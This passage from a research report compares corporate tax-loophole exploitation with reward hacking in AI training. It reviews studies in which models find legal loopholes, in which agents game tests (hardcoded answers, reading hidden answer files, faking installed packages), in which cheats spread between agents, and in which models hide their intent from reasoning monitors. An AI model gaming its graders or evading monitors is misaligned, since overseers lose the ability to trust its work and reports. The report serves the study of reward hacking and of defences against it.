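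In another task, the researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked the models to fill it in. The reasoning models again did much better than Llama, but even the best model fully matched only slightly more than half of the 144 steps. This is a weak result for strategies that were probably in the models' training data, and it suggests that they had memorized few of the details.

### A strategy that nobody had recorded

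In the hardest task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models from 2024 the passages of law, the starting position and the goal, and asked them to devise a whole strategy. A tax expert graded the 72 answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 of 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7 of 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One of o1-preview's working strategies appears to be new. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no record of it. Like most new tax strategies, it combines existing legal components in an unexpected way. The expert judged that it works under the passages of law in the prompt, but no court has considered it, and a judge could still reject it under a purpose test.

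The models also had much less searching to do, because their prompts contained only the few relevant provisions, selected by an expert who already knew of a strategy that used them. By contrast, an adviser in the earlier example of a tax code with 100 provisions faced 161,700 possible groups of three.

They were also poor judges of complete strategies. When the newer models graded a sample of the answers, their grades had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's. A model could therefore generate thousands of strategies cheaply, but an expert would still have to find the good ones. If the expert charges $1,000 an hour and needs three hours to check each strategy, finding one that works would cost about $10,000 at o1-preview's success rate.

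All of these models are much less capable than those available in late 2026, so the results almost certainly understate what AI systems can do now. The researchers also asked for tax strategies outright, so the results measure only ability, not whether a model would look for them unprompted.

### Errors in German regulations

More recently, Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to look for a simpler kind of flaw in German regulations. The German constitution requires every government regulation to cite the statute that authorizes it, and any provision that the cited authority does not cover is void. Ringe and Folkerts report a "substantial number" of flaws in German law that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded.

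For example, a July 2026 amendment made an expert council's papers confidential. According to Ringe and Folkerts, the power to regulate the council comes from subsection (1a) of the statute, but the amendment cites only subsection (1). Someone who wanted the papers might therefore argue that the confidentiality rule is void. The government could reply that subsection (1a) refers to "the regulation under subsection 1", and a court might accept that.

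Finding such an error takes more patience than ingenuity. A lawyer can check one citation in minutes, but few people would check thousands without a particular reason. Language models make that kind of search easy, so they could expose many gaps even if they are no better at legal analysis than the people who missed them.

Ringe and Folkerts also point out that courts block most legal exploits through interpretation. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) suggests machines that "take rules more seriously than their authors" can find loopholes before lawyers do. Reading rules literally works well for finding gaps, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a judge will let anyone use them.

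### Searching a formal model of tax law

A computer can also search for loopholes without a language model if somebody first translates the law into code. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for a small set of laws about how multinationals organize themselves. Their simulated company owns a patent and can earn fixed amounts from it in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. It can set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer its ownership, and use Bermuda as a tax haven.

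The program tries many sequences of these actions and calculates what the group keeps after tax and setup costs. Plans that cover all four markets earn the same revenue, so they should leave the group with about the same amount if the law treats equivalent structures alike.

Fratrič and colleagues ranked these plans by profit and found that profit fell in sharp steps down the ranking. Suppose the best plans keep $900 million, $899 million and $898 million, and the next one keeps $840 million. The $58 million drop suggests that the plans above it share a legal trick that the plans below it lack. In the actual results, plans in the most profitable group applied each of two Dutch tax provisions about three times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program then searched the profitable structures for common features and recovered the outline of the Double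 Irish with a Dutch Sandwich.

This shows that the method works on a known loophole, but the researchers had chosen the countries, laws and actions with that loophole in mind. A step can also have an innocent cause, such as a generous credit that the legislature wanted companies to claim.

The steps are between tax plans rather than levels of skill, so they are not direct evidence that exploitation jumps as capability grows. But they illustrate how discovery can cause a jump without any fixed cost. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a structure that saves $50 million. A searcher saves nothing until it finds one, then saves $50 million at once. The average saving across searchers still rises smoothly, as it does when fixed costs differ between companies. It is about $5 million after 100 attempts, $32 million after 1,000 and $48 million after 3,000.

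The main obstacle to scaling up this method was translating law into code, which Fratrič and colleagues found even larger language models did too unreliably. *Law And Order* (2026), which tests newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar task, illustrates how much work this involves. In a free tax-preparation package, the program for the main American individual tax form alone has 2,441 lines.

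### Learning to exploit 72 rule systems

Liu and colleagues run their experiments on SocioHack, a benchmark of 72 simulated rule systems, and never ask the model to find a loophole. Thirty-two of the systems come from real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed, in areas such as international tax, drug patents, bankruptcy and airline tickets. The researchers removed the later amendments and trained the model on the original rules. Another 20 systems contain invented rules with planted loopholes, and in the last 20, those rules are set in fictional worlds.

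Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, then writes several plans in ordinary language.
2. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, converts each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and scores them.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. The other plans earn more if they score higher than the rest of the group or beat the best score so far.
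4. Training makes the high-earning plans more likely, and the system adds a patch against each successful loophole before the next round.

Recall is the share of real amendments that address a loophole the model found. For the invented and fictional rules, it is the share of planted loopholes the model found. Precision is the share of the model's strategies that match an amendment. The next table compares training with three ways of using a similar number of attempts without training.

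| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Many plans in a single round | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolving the plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

The trained model's 61.25% is striking because regulators often closed these loopholes only after people had used them. But the model reached 53.75% before the experiment's training just by writing many plans, so that training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model's earlier training data may also have included news reports and policy documents that describe the real loopholes.

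The fictional worlds are a useful check because a model cannot simply remember their loopholes. On them, training did worse than writing many plans at once. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on planted loopholes to the design of those systems, which leaves little to discover after the main flaw. They also found that a model trained on the real rules scored more than 15 points higher on the fictional and invented rules than a model trained on those directly. This is better evidence that the model learned a general skill, although the figure is for the best of several saved versions.

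About 13% of the distinct strategies for the real rules matched no amendment. Some may be new loopholes, while others may not work. In the drug-patent system, the model's early discoveries corresponded to reforms from 2003 and 2013, and its later ones corresponded to proposals that Congress has not enacted. This suggests that such a search can find loopholes before reforms close them, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of the proposals.

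### Penalties, patches and refusals

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in each scoring system by factors from 0 to 20. With higher penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but its recall stayed about the same. One reason may be that a plan that complies with the letter of the rules often triggers no penalty.

Recall also counts a loophole as found if even one plan uses it, so a penalty could make the model use a loophole much less often without lowering recall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties fail to deter exploitation.

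Changing the training method did not help much either. Across three systems, including the one for international tax, average recall was 70% without any such change and 57% with the most effective one. That change made the model's answers less varied, which limits its search for legitimate plans too.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real rule systems. The model kept finding loopholes, but in the drug-patent and credit-card systems, its later plans often kept the same underlying exploit and adapted the description to the wording of the patches. Multinationals did something similar when they relabeled debt to get around older limits on interest deductions.

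The patches helped somewhat, however. Scores peaked early in most of the five systems, and by the last round no plan passed the checks in four of them. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches targeted the visible wording of an exploit rather than its mechanism. Removing the reward for the mechanism might have worked better, but they did not test this systematically.

How often the model refused to look for loopholes depended heavily on the wording of the request. It often refused when asked directly about vulnerabilities in realistic rules, but almost never when asked to maximize a score under the same rules. When asked to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. A model's refusal to list loopholes is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when given a target to meet.

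### Recall by model size

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the real rules with four more models, for five in all.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 51.56% | 88.18% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 51.88% | 92.64% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 46.88% | 89.97% |
| Gemma4-E4B | About 5 billion active | 46.25% | 86.42% |

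The largest model found the most loopholes, but the results do not consistently support the claim that exploitation grows with capability. Within each newer family, the larger model did not do meaningfully better than the smaller one, and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model found fewer loopholes than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The families differ in their training data and methods, so differences between families may have nothing to do with size.

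Liu and colleagues say that these results do not establish a scaling law. All five models are fairly small, and none is close to the strongest systems of late 2026. Because the range is narrow, the lack of a trend is only weak evidence against the claim that exploitation grows with skill, and it does not support that claim. The results do show that a model can rediscover about half of these loopholes without exceptional ability, at least when they have been described in public.

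### Simulated outcomes and AI judges

In SocioHack, a loophole works if the simulator awards it points. No auditor asks for documents, no other company changes its prices, and no court considers what the legislature meant. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

Gemini 3 Flash acts as both the simulator and the judge that matches plans to amendments. Its judgments agreed with the final human label on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. This is reassuring, but two human annotators agreed with each other only 83% of the time, so some matches are a matter of opinion.

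The matching can also overrate broad plans. In the airline system, one paragraph of advice on finding cheap fares matched nine of the ten amendments because it listed many well-known tricks. A regulator would learn more from nine plans that each explained one flaw in detail, but recall would be the same.

Shelter Check depends less on AI judges because an expert graded the complete strategies. But it includes only 36 strategies from one country, so a few debatable grades could change the ranking of the models.

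### Testing a law before it takes effect

The same search could help legislators. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to test a draft rule before enactment, with experts checking each apparent loophole. This could be valuable because the flaws are already in the text before anyone can profit from them, as with the two strategies in Shelter Check that exploit the wording of the 2017 tax act. Software companies already work this way. Shapiro describes how Microsoft began checking device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, with a logical tool that catches bugs before release.

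The tools for tax law are less mature. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, by then an older model, found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three kinds of prompt. It recommends having a language model translate the statute into formal rules, then using a logic program to check them. The checking would be reliable, but any error in the translation would carry over into the result.

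How much a legislature gains also depends on which model tax advisers use. Suppose a draft law has 20 gaps, and the legislature's model finds 12, which the drafters close. Advisers with an equally good model that makes unrelated mistakes would find about five of the remaining eight. Advisers with the same model might find almost none, because it would miss the same eight gaps. Advisers with a better model, which finds the original 12 and four more, would have those four left to use. A government therefore benefits most if its search is at least as good as the one its taxpayers can buy.

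Private advisers have several advantages over governments. They can search laws that are already in force, whereas closing an old gap may require new legislation. They need only one strategy that works for their client, and they can keep it secret. Schneier (2026) says in *AIs Hacking the Law* that AI's discovery of legal loopholes is still in its early stages but "definitely something that's coming".

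Cheaper searches could also change how advisers sell tax strategies. In the earlier example of a mass-marketed shelter, designing a strategy for a single client paid off only if the client had at least $21 million of gains to shelter. If AI cut the design cost from $4 million to $100,000, that threshold would fall to $1.5 million. An adviser could then design a different strategy for each client instead of selling one to hundreds. The IRS would then learn much less from promoters' lists of investors, which helped it with Son of BOSS.

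Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers to give the government a head start. They published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to use AI to help taxpayers avoid tax. A well-funded adviser could still build a similar dataset. At nine hours per strategy and $1,000 an hour, the expert time for all 36 would cost about $324,000, roughly what KPMG earned from the average BLIPS client.

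## What carries over to reward specification

Economists and lawyers studied a problem much like the reward designer's long before AI researchers did. A *complete contract* would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation, and in practice nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation, adding detail takes time, and they cannot measure some of what they care about. They may also leave a gap on purpose and fill it once they know more, much as a legislature may leave a vague word for the courts to interpret.

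"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human paid by the box would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. Companies know that a court may read implied terms into the tax code, whereas a reward function has none unless its designers build them in.

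### How companies differ from trained models

Much of a company's willingness to use a loophole predates the tax rule that contains it. Training, by contrast, makes rewarded behavior more frequent, so a model that finds an exploit by chance becomes more inclined to use it again. Evidence from tax avoidance therefore probably understates how much exploitation a flawed reward would produce. But developers can also train a model to avoid exploits, which legislatures cannot do to companies.

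Courts can cancel a tax saving years later, and most marketed schemes fail when challenged. In training, the grader gives the reward immediately, and the reward changes the model before anyone reviews what it did. Developers can discard the model, but only if they notice the exploit. This is another reason tax evidence underestimates exploitation in training, and remedies that rely on later review may work less well there.

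Fear of bad publicity and legal penalties also makes companies less willing to avoid tax. As the earlier calculation showed, this reluctance can hide much of the effect of skill. A model in training has no reputation to protect, so it is more like a company that is willing to avoid tax. Tax data may therefore understate both how much models exploit specification gaps and how much skill increases that exploitation.

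Lobbying biases the inference in the opposite direction. Some tax gaps stay open because influential people want them open, so a low tax rate can make exploitation look greater than it is. For the same reason, a failed patch can make it look as if a determined designer could achieve less than they actually could. Reward designers rarely face organized opposition, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that an advanced AI system would withhold information from its designers to keep them from rewriting its reward.

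Most tax studies also cover years when finding a loophole required expensive experts. In the fixed-cost example, cutting the cost from $1 million to $100,000 shrinks the jump in shifted profit from $13.3 million to $1.3 million and lets much smaller companies start shifting profit. As AI makes it cheaper to search for loopholes, past tax data will probably overstate how suddenly exploitation starts and understate how many optimizers exploit a gap. Nobody has measured the size of any of these biases, so tax results can suggest which remedies to test on AI systems but not how large their effects will be.

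### Difficulty, instructions and memory

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) shows how much an AI system's use of exploits depends on its circumstances. The researchers planted known exploits in text games and recorded which models used them. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, an agent could open a file containing the answer, or guess a single letter and trigger a bug that filled in the rest of the word.

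Most models hacked more when tasks were harder, a pattern also seen in Thaman's tests. The researchers made Wordle harder, for example, by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. Companies behave somewhat similarly, since those with good investment opportunities used fewer tax shelters.

Telling models to follow the rules reduced hacking, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but neither eliminated it. Pressure had surprisingly little effect, and two of the five models hacked less when told that their existence depended on winning.

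The researchers also varied how hard the answer file was to find. Two models opened it in every run when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it. The small effort of searching thus completely changed their behavior, although their skill was the same, much as a fixed cost changes what companies do.

In another test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Companies likewise have little reason to dismantle a tax structure they have already paid for. The models' repeated use of the exploit may partly reflect differences between them, because those most inclined to hack would both start early and continue.

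The main benchmark's prompts did not forbid opening other files, so some models may have found the answer while exploring. Results for one exploit also did not reliably predict results for another. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden answers, but it exploited bugs in 28% of runs.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Few of KPMG's clients could have invented the tax shelters they used. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether exploits also spread among AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

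Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

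KPMG's opinion letters played a similar role for buyers of shelters. The main difference is that these agents could already write the cheat themselves. Vaid's results are therefore stronger evidence for the spread of willingness to cheat than for the spread of skill, although a working example did help some agents.

Researchers studying how tax shelters spread have difficulty telling whether companies influenced each other or were already similar. Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so existing similarities between agents cannot explain the main result. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

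Cheating did not spread on the networks' second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its behavior may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. For some models, testing agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

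### One coding task, four responses

Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, but those tests can accept wrong answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked two AI models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of them and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, which supports the claim that the ability to exploit gaps grows with skill. Both models could see part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32%.

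A simplified version of such a task shows how the four tax remedies might work. Suppose a model earns 100 points if its code passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers passes 90% of the time. The designer can respond in several ways:

- **Targeted patch:** a new test blocks stored answers, but another shortcut still works 60% of the time.
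- **Disclosure:** a model that tries honestly, fails and reports the failure earns 50 points. In a stricter version, reviewers also catch a third of unreported shortcuts and cancel their reward.
- **Purpose test:** a judge reads the code and rejects 70% of shortcuts, along with 5% of honest solutions.
- **Limit on all gains:** the designer either caps the reward at 50 points or reduces it when independent graders disagree. Disagreement leaves a shortcut with a third of its reward and an honest solution with five sixths.

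| Response | Average points, honest attempt | Average points, best shortcut | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Targeted patch | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Disclosure alone | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Disclosure with audits | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Purpose test | 38 | 27 | −11 |
| Cap of 50 points | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Discount for disagreement | 33 | 30 | −3 |

The ranking depends entirely on the invented numbers, so the important question is how realistic they are.

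### Patched graders

The most direct evidence from AI concerns targeted patches. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that AI models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks that developers use to test agents. Many tasks had several independent gaps. In one task, an agent was supposed to set up a virtual display but could pass by installing empty packages, starting a fake process or replacing the program that reports the screen size. Blocking one of these methods left the others open.

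Zhong and colleagues automated the patching. One AI model attacks the grader, another patches it, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. They then told a stronger model to try exploits that other researchers had published. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where all the tasks share a grader, but only from 50% to 39% on the more varied Terminal Bench.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did better on Terminal Bench by first moving the grader to a separate environment that the agent could not alter. The next table shows how often Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully without hints, and how often it passed when it attempted the tasks honestly.

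| Grader | Cheating succeeds | Honest attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate, with one round of repairs | 24.5% | 93.8% |
| Separate, with repeated repairs | 12.1% | 91.2% |

More than half of the improvement came from separating the grader. Tax patches also held better when they used a number that companies could not easily manipulate. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the grader patches. It is a weaker model than Opus 5, but it could read the grader's code while it searched for gaps. A designer with that advantage may not need a model as strong as the one it is defending against.

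When Opus 5 could also read the grader, it still succeeded 63.1% of the time after the repairs, down from 99.3% before them. Access to the grader makes this case closer to tax, where everyone can read the statute. Models in training usually cannot see the grader, but they may make thousands of attempts, and one success is enough for training to start reinforcing an exploit. The 12.1% figure is therefore an optimistic guide to what would happen in training.

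Patches can also block legitimate work, much as interest caps penalize ordinary borrowing from banks. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the AI-written repair tests that gave a clear result rejected the known correct fix. Checking each new test against a correct solution catches such errors, but a single reference solution may not be enough. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' system checked patches that way but still blocked a legitimate method of compiling code.

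Developers already patch their training environments. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied solutions from a project's stored history or from other copies of its code. The developers removed those files and protected the tests from changes. Removing the source of an exploit is probably a more durable fix than the patches in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which often targeted an exploit's wording and left its mechanism intact.

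### Reporting shortcuts

Vaid's experiments come close to testing disclosure, because agents could report the faulty test instead of cheating. But the agents earned nothing for reporting it, so the experiments do not show whether rewarding disclosure would work.

The experiments do suggest that warnings work better before the system has accepted a cheat. When nobody had labeled the cheat, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 82% cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if it had not. Britain's disclosure rules for tax schemes similarly aim to expose schemes early.

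Disclosure can backfire if reporting a problem leads to punishment. Under the American schedule of uncertain tax positions, companies reported smaller reserves but kept claiming the tax benefits. Vaid describes a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to detect reward hacking in models' written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, strongly optimized agents kept hacking but hid their intent.

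Rewarding reports of failure avoids some of this pressure but creates another gap. Suppose an honest attempt at a harder version of the coding task succeeds only 10% of the time. Trying, and reporting failure if the attempt fails, earns 55 points on average, while falsely claiming to have tried and failed earns 50 with almost no work. The designer would have to check the reports as well as the code.

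### Graders that judge intent

A model that reads submitted code and judges whether it solves the problem is the closest counterpart to a purpose test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one in training. After a submission passed its tests, another model examined the code and the grader for signs of reward hacking, and the submission received no reward if that model classified it as a successful hack. This shows that developers can use such a model in training, but not how much hacking it prevents.

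The evidence on how well AI judges work is mixed. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Zhong and colleagues checked 49 tasks on which their judge had reported hacks, and found no false accusations. But Rajan cites a study in which an AI judge identified malicious code changes with only 55.4% accuracy. Blatant exploits may be easier for AI judges to catch.

In the coding example, cheating is again the better strategy for the model if the judge catches fewer than about 58% of shortcuts. A judge used during training has an advantage over a court because it can act before the model earns a reward. But a model may face the same judge thousands of times and learn which shortcuts the judge misses, while a company rarely goes to court. Baker and colleagues' result suggests that this kind of learning can happen.

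Vaid also found that 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, although the reviewer had rejected nearly all of those cheats. These agents faced no penalty for rejection, so the result is weak evidence about training, where rejection would reduce the reward. It is still a good reason to keep rejected exploits out of the records that other agents read.

### Caps and uncertainty discounts

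Like a minimum tax, the cap of 50 points in the coding example reduces the gain from every exploit, but cheating still earns more than honest work because halving every reward does not change which action is best. A minimum tax can change a company's decision because moving profit also has costs that the tax does not reduce. If cheating carried a separate penalty of 30 points that the cap did not reduce, cheating would gain 20 points without the cap and lose 5 with it.

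Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a related argument for weaker rewards on measurable tasks. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. This works only if teachers have some other reason to teach well. Similarly, the system in Wang and Huang's model must already give some weight to what the designer wants. If the evaluation rewards each measured quality exactly as much as the designer values it, an unmeasured quality of equal value gets a share 1 − λ of the weight, where λ is the evaluation's influence. Reducing λ from 0.8 to 0.4 raises that share from 20% to 60%.

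An uncertainty discount is more selective than a cap. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action this score:

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ*ₘ* + βσ*ₕ*))

Here μ is the action's average estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among several learned estimates of that value, and σₕ is the disagreement among human graders. λ now sets the strength of the discount, and α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose λ is 2 and both weights are 0.5. An action with an estimated value of 8, σₘ of 1 and σₕ of 3 scores 8/5 = 1.6. An action with an estimated value of 5 and no disagreement scores 5, so the agent prefers it.

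Singha tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent could head for a goal or collect misleading rewards from trap squares. On the largest grid, the discount reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard method. The paper gives two very different counts of trap visits for that grid, but both imply a fall of more than 90%.

But the agent did not necessarily do what the designer wanted. In a simpler comparison, its average true reward was −4.0, better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative. An agent can avoid traps by doing very little, just as a rule against tax avoidance can reduce ordinary investment.

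The test also favored the discount, because Singha designed the three simulated human graders to disagree about the traps, which were where the reward was wrong. Real graders might all make the same mistake, and the discount would then treat a bad reward as reliable. A more convincing test would use real graders who did not know where the traps were, and would count how often the agent reached the goal as well as how often it avoided the traps.
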